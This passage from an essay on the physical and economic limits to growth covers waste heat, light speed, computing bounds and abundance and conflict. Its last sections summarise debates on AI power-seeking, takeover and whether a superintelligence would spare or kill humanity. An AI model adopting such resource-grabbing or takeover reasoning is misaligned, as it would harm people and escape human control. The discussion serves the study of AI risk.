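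Solar power largely avoids this problem, because collectors on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But an agent that relies on the Earth's sunlight would be using all of it after about 300 years of 3 per cent growth. Growth at that rate can therefore continue for only a few centuries on one planet, whatever the energy source.

If an agent stopped growing and used a constant 510 TW, the deuterium in the sea would last about a billion years.

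### The speed of light

Beyond the solar system, an agent can keep growing only by reaching new stars. If its territory is a sphere of radius X, the volume grows at rate r when the radius grows at r/3, so the edge has to move outwards at a speed of rX/3. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, when

X = 3c / r.

For growth of 3 per cent a year, this radius is 100 light-years and encloses some 16,000 stars. For 15 per cent, it is 20 light-years and encloses about 130 stars. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the Asimov limit, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

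Even if an agent expanded at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as the cube of time, because a sphere of radius ct has a volume of (4/3)π(ct)³. The yearly growth rate after t years would be 3/t, which is 0.3 per cent at a thousand years and three parts in a million at a million years. Exponential growth at any fixed rate eventually overtakes cubic growth. Because the Milky Way is a thin disc, the number of stars within the sphere would grow only as the square of time once the sphere was thicker than the disc. In Murphy's example of energy use growing 2.3 per cent a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy in about 2,400 years, but light takes 100,000 years to cross it.

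### Whether value can grow without matter

Economists measure growth in value, and a better song can be worth more without using more energy. An economy might therefore keep growing after its use of matter and energy levels off.

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that economic growth could not continue at present rates for ten thousand years. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, which over ten thousand years would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his comparison with the number of atoms, about 10⁵⁷ in the solar system and 10⁷⁰ in the galaxy. Each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Even at 2 per cent a year, the economy would grow by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy in about 8,200 years.

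Hanson wrote this in reply to another economist, Bryan Caplan, who had objected to his earlier posts in Econlib (2009). "Economics is about value, not matter," Caplan wrote. He saw no reason why growth could not continue forever in simulated worlds, as long as people accepted virtual goods as substitutes for real ones. After Hanson's reply, Caplan offered a thought experiment, also in Econlib (2009), in which the universe contains only one person and a virtual reality machine where anything he thinks of happens. If he finds this as good as reality, Caplan asked, why not say that his standard of living is infinitely higher than ours? Hanson answered that virtual experiences, however enjoyable, were unlikely to be worth that much.

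Caplan's example shows that the value one person gets need not be proportional to the matter he uses, but it doesn't show that the value is infinite. One of his readers pointed out that an endless series of satisfied wishes can have a finite total value if each is worth less than the one before. Another noted that a simulation runs on a real computer, whose owner has to choose between adding more minds and giving the existing ones richer worlds. So even if a fixed amount of matter could satisfy one person, it could not satisfy a growing population.

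Population was Hanson's main concern. He expected economic growth to fall below the rate at which populations can grow, after which average income would fall towards subsistence. This would happen only if people, or copies of minds, kept multiplying whenever they could afford to. Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggests that culture might prevent this if it keeps changing faster than genes do.

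*Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* also questions whether atoms are the right unit, since smaller structures might hold more information or more minds. Using them would not delay the limit for long. Lloyd's estimate of about 2 × 10³¹ bits in a kilogram is about 33,000 bits per hydrogen atom. If value were proportional to bits, an economy that doubled every 15 years would use up that extra capacity in about 225 years.

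Toby Ord raised a more serious difficulty in 2009, quoted in a reader's comment on the essay *This Can't Go On*. Physicists think, though they have not proved, that a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If so, one of those states is the most valuable, and value has a maximum. But nobody knows how large that maximum is or how fast it rises with the size of the region. A thousand bits can be arranged in about 10³⁰¹ ways, and no law of physics makes the best arrangement worth only a thousand times as much as a single bit. Hanson's conclusion therefore needs a limit on how much an agent can value an arrangement of matter, as well as a limit on the amount of matter. His assumption that value is limited in this way is about minds rather than physics, though it seems reasonable for people, since it is hard to imagine anyone being 10¹⁴⁰ times better off.

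### Murphy's argument from prices

In a 2022 paper, Murphy argues from prices instead. Suppose energy and materials stop growing when they make up half the economy, while other sectors keep the whole economy growing by 2.3 per cent a year. The share of energy and materials would fall to 5 per cent after a century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food and energy would become almost free, even though they would still be essential and nobody could produce more. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because a single person could then afford to buy the entire supply and raise the price.

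If physical goods are worth P a year and can never fall below a share s of the economy, the whole economy can never exceed P/s. In Murphy's illustration, the share starts at a half and cannot fall below a quarter, so the economy doubles once, over about 30 years, and then stops growing. He admits that the quarter is arbitrary. With a minimum of 1 per cent, the economy could grow fiftyfold over about 170 years.

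The history of farming is evidence against a high minimum share of output. Most people worked on the land in 1800, and food is as necessary as ever, yet farms now produce only about 1 per cent of American output. But farming's share fell while harvests were growing, and Murphy is asking what happens once supply stops growing. If there is more than enough food and energy then, competing sellers will keep prices low, but if richer people keep finding new uses for energy, they will bid up its price and Murphy's limit will apply.

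Improving energy efficiency can postpone the limit, though not for long. In an earlier blog post, *Can Economic Growth Last?* (Do the Math, 2011), Murphy guesses that overall efficiency has improved by about 1 per cent a year, which means doubling every 70 years. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their power into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Computing has far more room to improve, so an economy of mostly computers could gain more than Murphy's examples suggest.

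### Dyson's plan for endless thought

An agent that stops growing will still exhaust its stock eventually if it uses a fixed amount every year. In 1979 Freeman Dyson described how a civilisation might think for ever on a finite store of energy. His plan relies on the universe continuing to cool, because the Landauer limit falls with temperature, so each thought needs less energy.

The civilisation alternates between activity and hibernation. If it spends half of its remaining energy in each active period, its total spending never exceeds its original store, E:

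E/2 + E/4 + E/8 + … = E.

If the temperature also halves between one active period and the next, each thought takes half as much energy as before, so every period contains as many thoughts as the first. The civilisation therefore has infinitely many thoughts if the periods continue forever.

Dyson included hibernation because cold bodies have trouble getting rid of heat. He assumed that a creature's speed of thought and its energy use per thought are both proportional to its temperature T, so its heat output falls as T² as it cools. But the most heat it can radiate falls as T³, so below a certain temperature it would overheat unless it slept for a growing share of the time. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present humanity could last for ever on roughly the energy that the sun emits in a few hours.

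The plan fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Dyson acknowledged that "in an accelerated universe everything is different". Every observer in such a universe has a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing happening now can ever affect them. According to theory, the horizon gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does, at a temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Once the universe has cooled to that temperature, the energy needed for each thought stops falling. Each active period has half the energy of the last and therefore half as many thoughts, so the total number of thoughts is finite.

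Reversible computing would not make the plan work, because the machine would still have to erase bits to correct occasional errors. Even a machine that never made an error would have a finite memory, and therefore a finite number of possible states, so if it ran forever, it would eventually repeat itself.

### Krauss and Starkman's bound

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated an upper limit on the total computing a civilisation could do if it gathered all its energy in one place. They imagined a shell of self-copying machines spreading outwards at nearly the speed of light, turning matter in their path into radiation and beaming it home.

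Radiation from beyond half the distance to the horizon would never arrive, so only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon can supply energy. The expansion of space also weakens the radiation as it travels. By their formula, this leaves an eighth of the remaining energy, for a total of 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Adding up the losses at each distance leaves over a third instead, so their total may be about three times too low, which makes little difference on this scale.

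Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at the horizon's temperature gives the number of bits the civilisation could ever process:

3.5 × 10⁶⁷ J ÷ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J per bit ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

Leaving the computers where the matter is would avoid the losses in transit, but each computer would have only a limited time to work before expansion cut it off from home. Krauss and Starkman found that this arrangement would process only about a sixth as much.

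"Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years. Starting from a single bit, it takes about 400 doublings to reach the paper's limit of roughly 10¹²⁰ bits processed, which is 600 years at 18 months each. Present computers are already far beyond one bit, so the time left is shorter. As with deuterium, exponential growth would exhaust this enormous stock within centuries.

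### Tipler's contrary view

In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2007) argues that the supply of energy will turn out to be unlimited. A closed universe is one whose space is finite and curves back on itself. In such a universe, gravitational energy is negative and exactly cancels all the positive energy. If the universe collapsed, its gravitational energy would fall without limit, so life would have ever more positive energy to use. Life could then have infinitely many experiences in the finite time before the universe ended.

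The universe's expansion would have to stop accelerating first. Tipler attributes the acceleration to the excess of matter over antimatter, and predicts that life will end the acceleration by converting matter completely into energy for its own use. He thinks the laws of physics require this. He argues that if the universe expanded forever, black holes would evaporate completely and destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids.

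There is little reason to accept Tipler's argument. Most physicists who study the problem think that information can survive a black hole's evaporation, in which case quantum mechanics doesn't require the universe to collapse. Nobody has observed the process that he expects life to use, or shown that using up matter would affect the acceleration.

Tipler's argument about crowding is more plausible. He holds that the more often intelligent life arises, the sooner it uses up all the resources and dies out. A single species would need at least 60 million years to use up the Virgo cluster, a group of galaxies 60 million light-years away, because it could not get there any faster. But if ten species began at the same time, spread evenly through a region, each would have less than half as far to go.

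This shows how early the resources could run out, but a species could choose to use them slowly. Tipler replies that no government could enforce restraint across a galaxy when its orders take thousands of years to arrive. He still expects other intelligent species to exist, with the nearest roughly 10 billion light-years away. No species can travel beyond about that distance while the universe's expansion accelerates, and he thinks that life must convert the matter further away too if the universe is to collapse.

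### Waiting for a colder universe

If a joule allows more computing in a colder universe, a patient civilisation might save its energy for later. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and propose it as a reason astronomers see no other civilisations. The background radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 K. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled below the temperature of the horizon, and a joule will then be enough for 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures as today. At that point the mass of the Earth could power more computing than the observable universe could now.

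A civilisation could collect the full 10³⁰ only by working extremely slowly, because its own waste heat would keep it warmer than the sky. The next table uses their examples of a supercluster-sized civilisation with about 2 × 10⁶² joules to spend, roughly the energy in the mass of all its stars. For comparison, the first row assumes it could spend everything now at the temperature of the sky.

| Time taken to spend the energy | Working temperature | Bits erased | Gain from waiting |
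|---|---|---|---|
| Spent now | 2.7 K | 10⁸⁵ | none |
| 10³³ years | 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 times |
| 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁹³ | 270 million times |
| As slowly as possible | about 10⁻³⁰ K | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ times |

Sandberg and colleagues list 10⁸⁰ for the second row, but the energy and temperature they use give 10⁹⁰. They consider the third row more realistic than the last, in which the civilisation would have to pause for 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. But the third row still depends on protons lasting 6 × 10⁴⁴ years, and experiments show only that they last more than about 10³⁴ years. The likely gain from waiting is therefore a factor of thousands or millions, which is enormous but far less than 10³⁰.

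The hypothesis can explain the empty sky only if civilisations not only gain from waiting but also arise early, spread widely, agree among themselves to wait, and guard their matter against latecomers. Sandberg and colleagues point out that waiting civilisations that wanted to keep as much mass as possible within reach would visibly move whole galaxies, and astronomers have seen no sign of this.

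### Why sleeping may be unnecessary

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation can compute now without giving up the later reward. The physicist Charles Bennett had earlier shown that computers need not erase information. They argue that erasure uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the sky.

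Suppose a civilisation has a hot block of matter and a cold one. Heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one can drive an engine that erases the memory and pushes its entropy into the cold block. This can continue until the blocks reach the same temperature. No heat has escaped into space, so the civilisation still has all its energy. When the sky is colder, the civilisation can run another engine between the blocks and the sky.

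Waiting pays only once a civilisation has used up every such difference within the matter it can reach, and can stop that matter from leaking energy. For a body at temperature T_R with a constant heat capacity C, the number of bits it can then erase under a sky at temperature T is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

If the body is at 300 K, waiting for the sky to cool from 2.7 K to 0.027 K multiplies N by about 105. Spending the energy gradually as the sky cools would lose nearly all of this gain. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the civilisation could postpone this wait by trapping some background radiation in a large box and using it as another cold block.

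The reply by Bennett and colleagues removes the reason to sleep now, but a cold sky is still valuable. An agent that radiates its waste heat into space, as satellites do, loses the later gain on every joule it spends. Even an agent that kept all its heat would do most of its computing in the distant future, because N grows almost in proportion to 1/T. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out much of cosmology, such as the limited number of photons in the background radiation, and that a fuller model might overturn both sides' conclusions. Neither side disputes that the total is finite if the acceleration continues.

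They also conclude that civilisations should take control of matter early, because natural processes keep using up its negentropy. How much a sleeper would lose depends on its technology. An agent that can turn mass completely into energy would lose little. But Sandberg and colleagues expect hydrogen to fall from about three-quarters of ordinary matter now to about 20 per cent within roughly a trillion years, so an agent that relied on fusion would lose most of its fuel while it slept.

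## Whether abundance removes the reasons to compete

A civilisation that saves its hydrogen for a colder universe has to keep others from taking it in the meantime. The difficulty depends on whether agents still compete for matter and energy when there is far more than any of them now uses. A larger supply can end some conflicts but not others, and the prospect of it can make people fight harder.

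### Drexler's argument for sharing

Drexler (2018), the engineer who proposed molecular manufacturing, argued in a talk that abundance would favour peace. He set out the argument again in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title refers to Pareto improvements, the economist's term for changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. The argument runs as follows:

1. While the total is fixed, one party can gain only what another loses.
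2. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but a party that takes 90 per cent still leaves the other poorer than before.
3. If the total grows a thousandfold, even a party with 10 per cent ends up far richer than it was.
4. Extra resources matter less to a party that already has plenty, so having nearly all of the new total is only slightly better than having half.
5. A party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance, and may lose what it would have had.
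6. Each party therefore does best by aiming for a division that the others will accept as reasonably fair.

Drexler expected abundance to make fighting over resources in the South China Sea look absurd. The rich could still be ahead. In his example, billionaires build starships while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft.

Growth on this scale would not use much of the solar system's resources. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Shulman estimates that capturing 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply about a million watts per person, some 400 times present use.

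### A worked example

Suppose two countries each have 1 unit of resources and the total is about to grow a thousandfold, from 2 units to 2,000. If they share the total equally, each gets 1,000. If one tries to seize 90 per cent and succeeds, it gets 1,800. If it fails, the war destroys the new industry and leaves that country with its original 1 unit.

With logarithmic utility, the value of x units is ln x, so every doubling is worth the same. Sharing is then worth ln 1,000 = 6.9, winning is worth ln 1,800 = 7.5, and failing is worth ln 1 = 0. A country gains on average by fighting only if its chance of winning, p, satisfies

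7.5p > 6.9, or p > 92 per cent.

With linear utility, every unit is worth the same, and the condition becomes

1,800p + 1(1 − p) > 1,000, or p > 56 per cent.

The next table shows how likely a country must be to win before it would fight. In the last column, a country that attacks and loses is left with 10 per cent of the enlarged total.

| Growth of the total | Logarithmic, failure forfeits the growth | Linear, failure forfeits the growth | Logarithmic, loser keeps 10% |
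|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% | 73% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% | 73% |
| 1,000,000 times | 96% | 56% | 73% |

The first column supports Drexler. As the expansion gets larger, a country has to be surer of winning before a fight makes sense. With linear utility, the chance of winning it needs never rises above 56 per cent, so a country with a 60 per cent chance would attack however much there was to share. It would also give up as much as 800 units to secure the larger share, which is 400 times what both countries had at the start.

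The last column shows that logarithmic utility alone is not enough to reach Drexler's conclusion. The logarithm of a share of the total is the logarithm of the share plus the logarithm of the total, so the size of the total does not affect a country's choice between two shares of it. Abundance discourages fighting in this model only if fighting could wreck the expansion or shut the loser out of it. Drexler does say that global destruction is one of the risks.

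He also thinks that people's desire for wealth levels off faster than a logarithm. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives the example that most people who receive $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that than about doubling an income of $100 million. If governments feel the same way, abundance makes sharing more attractive even when the loser of a fight keeps something.

The essay acknowledges that this depends on governments seeing the whole expansion as a single choice. At 3.5 per cent a year, a thousandfold expansion takes 200 years. Even if industry doubled every year, a government that planned only a year ahead would take only one doubling into account. With logarithmic utility, it would fight if its chance of winning was above 54 per cent.

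Safety is another reason to want more than a fair share. When one country arms to defend itself, its neighbour may see a threat and arm in turn, and richer countries can build more weapons. Drexler believes future technology will allow defences that work even against a much richer opponent, but he leaves the detailed case for other work. Without such defences, a country might fight for a larger share than it wanted to consume.

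### How expected abundance can increase conflict

Unlike Drexler's parties, who can safely wait for the expansion, the people modeled in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition* (Grossman and Mendoza, 2002) may die before it happens. In the model, many identical people draw on a common pool of resources, such as fish in the sea. Each person divides their time between leisure and competing for resources, and gets a share of the pool equal to their share of the total effort spent competing. People who consume more are more likely to survive to the next period.

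For a large population, the fraction of time that each person spends competing is

R = (α + S × V) / γ,

up to a maximum of 1. Here α is the value people put on consumption for its own sake, γ is the value they put on leisure, and V is how much better it is to survive than to die. S is the sensitivity of survival to consumption. If 1 per cent more food raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, S is 0.2.

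Some invented numbers show how this works. Let α be 1, γ be 5 and V be 10.

| Situation | S | Time spent competing | If people expect a better future (V = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| Good year | 0.02 | 24% | 26% |

Scarcity increases conflict because a little extra food makes a large difference to a starving person's chance of survival. Expecting abundance also increases conflict because only survivors will enjoy the better future, which makes survival worth more. Everyone competes harder, but because the competitors are identical, nobody gains a larger share.

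If people are desperate enough, this waste outweighs the benefit of the better future, so the prospect of plenty leaves them worse off. Grossman and Mendoza call this the "paradox of anticipated abundance". In their model, it occurs only under extreme scarcity, when the chance of survival is less than S (20 per cent in the famine above). It does not occur if the supply is the same in every period.

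They cite historical evidence for the link between scarcity and conflict. Famines in premodern China repeatedly led to banditry, and an economic history of Easter Island describes violent conflict after the islanders had used up their palm trees. The Easter Island case has since weakened. In 2024 J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, who studied the genomes of 15 islanders, found no sign that the population had collapsed before Europeans arrived.

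The model's results match the worked example about logarithmic and linear utility. If survival doesn't depend on consumption, S is zero, and people with logarithmic utility spend the same time competing regardless of the pool's size. Grossman and Mendoza point out that in earlier models with linear utility, a larger pool causes more conflict.

Grossman and Mendoza disagree with Drexler about which course is more dangerous. In both accounts, expecting plenty makes survival more valuable. Drexler's parties keep the peace because fighting would put their future at risk, whereas Grossman and Mendoza's people compete because the risk comes from going without. Grossman and Mendoza note that people would compete less if competing could itself kill them. A well-fed country could still behave like the starving people if it feared that a rival would control the new industry and shut it out.

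### Goals that no supply can satisfy

A goal is satiable if resources beyond some finite amount add nothing to it. It is open-ended if more resources always help, even slightly. Both countries in the worked example have open-ended goals, including the one with logarithmic utility. For an agent with an open-ended goal, any finite supply is limited in the sense that the agent wants more than there is.

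The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that even modest-looking goals can be open-ended. Unless its designers were very careful, he wrote, a robot built to play chess would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, explains that the robot could use more computing power to choose better moves and more money to hire chess tutors. It would also try to get these resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

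An agent with many goals will keep wanting more resources if even one of those goals is open-ended. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point. A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile it. The same people may want to keep improving the world for as long as they can, and once they have enough of everything else, they will put their remaining resources toward that goal.

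An AI can also keep finding uses for more resources even when its goal sounds limited. An AI that wanted only to have a certain car painted red could keep using resources to check that the car was red and to defend it against anyone who might repaint it. Each extra check would add very little certainty, but the AI would have no better use for the resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with widely different goals would all seek resources as a means to those goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test how general this tendency is, modelling an agent with randomly chosen desires. The agent tended to make choices that left less to chance and that preserved its desires, but Gallow found no reason to think it more likely than not that it would choose to acquire resources. Critics reply that his models contain no action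 like gathering resources now to use later, which is the main reason for wanting them.

The people who build real agents partly determine whether those agents are satiable. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AI systems what they want when it is easy to provide, so that they have less reason to cheat to get it. It warns that this will stop being safe once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity, because they could then take control to secure what they want.

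### Goods that cannot be multiplied

Some goods stay scarce however much matter and energy there is. Only one person can be the richest, and a country that wants to be stronger than its neighbour can succeed only if the neighbour is weaker. Economists call such goods positional, a term Fred Hirsch introduced in 1976. A particular place is scarce because there is only one of it. If two peoples regard the same hill as holy, finding similar hills on other planets will not settle their dispute.

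People care about rank. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two imaginary societies. In one they would earn $50,000 and most others $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 and most others $200,000, with prices the same in both. About half chose the first. Far fewer were willing to accept less holiday time in order to have more than others. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that concern for rank varies from one good to another.

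Drexler accepts that competition for rank limits his argument, but he thinks abundance would help because everyone could have a high standard of living even in an unequal society. He is more worried about people who want power over others, since no increase in supply can satisfy two people who each want to rule the other.

The effect of a thousandfold increase in supply therefore depends on what agents want:

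| What an agent wants | Effect of a thousandfold increase in supply |
|---|---|
| A fixed amount, such as enough food | Ends the shortage, if the agent can get its share |
| More, with each doubling worth the same | Makes fighting less attractive, if a failed fight would forfeit the growth |
| More, with each unit worth the same | Makes winning a fight more valuable |
| More than others have | None |
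| One particular place | None, though rivals have more to bargain or fight with |

### Whether a superintelligence would leave the Earth its sunlight

Some writers argue that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, would leave people alone because far more resources are available elsewhere. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* points out that the Earth has only about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass, and that taking it would mean a conflict with humans, while using asteroids would not. The essay predicts that machines would move into space and that the human and machine economies would separate. This argument doesn't depend on the superintelligence being kind, only on the drawbacks of taking the Earth outweighing the benefits.

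Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replied with an analogy. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he wouldn't necessarily send it to any stranger who asked. Similarly, a superintelligence building a swarm around the sun would end up with slightly less energy if it left a gap for the Earth and directed the swarm's waste heat elsewhere, so it would need a reason to do so.

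Trade would not necessarily give a stronger agent a reason to leave a weaker one its resources. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade reduces the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the calculation applies only if each country keeps its land and workers. A country able to take the other's land would be better off doing so if it could produce more with that land than it gained from trade. Similarly, when cars replaced horses, owners sent many horses to slaughter because the animals' work was now worth less than their feed.

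Critics objected that Arnault does give to charity, and that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a smaller request than asking for a gift. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth has little effect on what he wants. He notes that human bodies use only about 800 billion watts in total, one part in 200,000 of the sunlight striking the Earth. A superintelligence that cared about people could therefore keep them alive even if the solar system were much smaller. A larger solar system reduces the share of resources a superintelligence would give up by sparing the Earth, but whether it would do so depends on what it wants.

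### Slight concern, trade and caution

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a discussion of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that even a very weak motive could be enough for a superintelligence to spare humanity, because it would give up so little by doing so. He estimated that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and many other causes that bring them no profit. Christiano could not see how anyone could be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that built it.

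The gains Soares describes are small. He says an indifferent AI could burn the Earth's living things for fuel, but all dry living matter holds only as much energy as the sunlight that strikes the Earth in about 36 hours. Soares replies that a completely indifferent AI would still take this energy, since it could have both the sun and the living things. He also thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it share human values in full.

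Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, develops Christiano's side. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the cost at well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. This fits Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. Greenblatt lists three kinds of motive that might lead an AI to accept the delay:

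- Concern. The AI might care a little about people as a result of its training.
- Trade. Other civilisations that cared about humans might pay the AI to keep them alive, or the AI might expect to meet some that would.
- Caution. The AI might suspect that it was in a simulation that someone had built to see how it treated weaker beings.

He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to spare people. But it might be too impatient to wait, or never act on such a minor aim. It might also kill people to gain power. He puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent, and expects about half of all people to die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One reader who accepted his reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, so the conclusion depends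 heavily on guesses about motives.

An AI that cared slightly about humans might also act on that concern in ways people would not welcome. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and still keep humans alive in shelters, or store their minds in computers using perhaps a trillionth of its resources.

A superintelligence might also kill people as a precaution, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on his essay disagreed, arguing that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the AI had.

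*John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) challenges the idea that people would die as a side effect of industrial growth. Levin expects people to fight back unless they lose all their power almost instantly, so he thinks either relatively few would die or everyone would. If he is right, the struggle for control matters more than the value of Earth's sunlight afterwards.

### Taking the nearest matter first

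Comparing the Earth with the whole solar system also leaves out the order in which an agent could reach resources. A superintelligence built on Earth would start with the Earth's factories, ores and power stations, and would need them to reach anything else. Readers raised this objection to *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, whose author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* says that even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems might make the Earth uninhabitable on its way to them.

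Waste heat could endanger people long before industry could use the sun's whole output. Industry on Earth that did not run on sunlight would reach the waste-heat limit of 510 trillion watts after fewer than five doublings of present power use. Christiano likewise thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more likely danger to people than a swarm that blocks the sun.

An agent with no rivals could avoid the damage by growing more slowly at first. By Ord's estimate, it would lose only one part in 60 billion by waiting a month. An agent with a rival could lose far more. Suppose two equal agents double in size every year and eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, the other ends up 6 per cent larger. The one that paused then gets 48.6 per cent of the total instead of 50, which is nearly 3 per cent less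 than it would have had.

If both agents agreed to pause, neither would lose its share, and both would again give up very little. One contributor to the 2024 discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* expects superintelligences to learn to make such agreements, because a race would be a foolish waste of resources. The contributor also warns that competition may first favour AIs that devote no resources to minor concerns, so the AIs that eventually make the agreements may no longer care about people at all.
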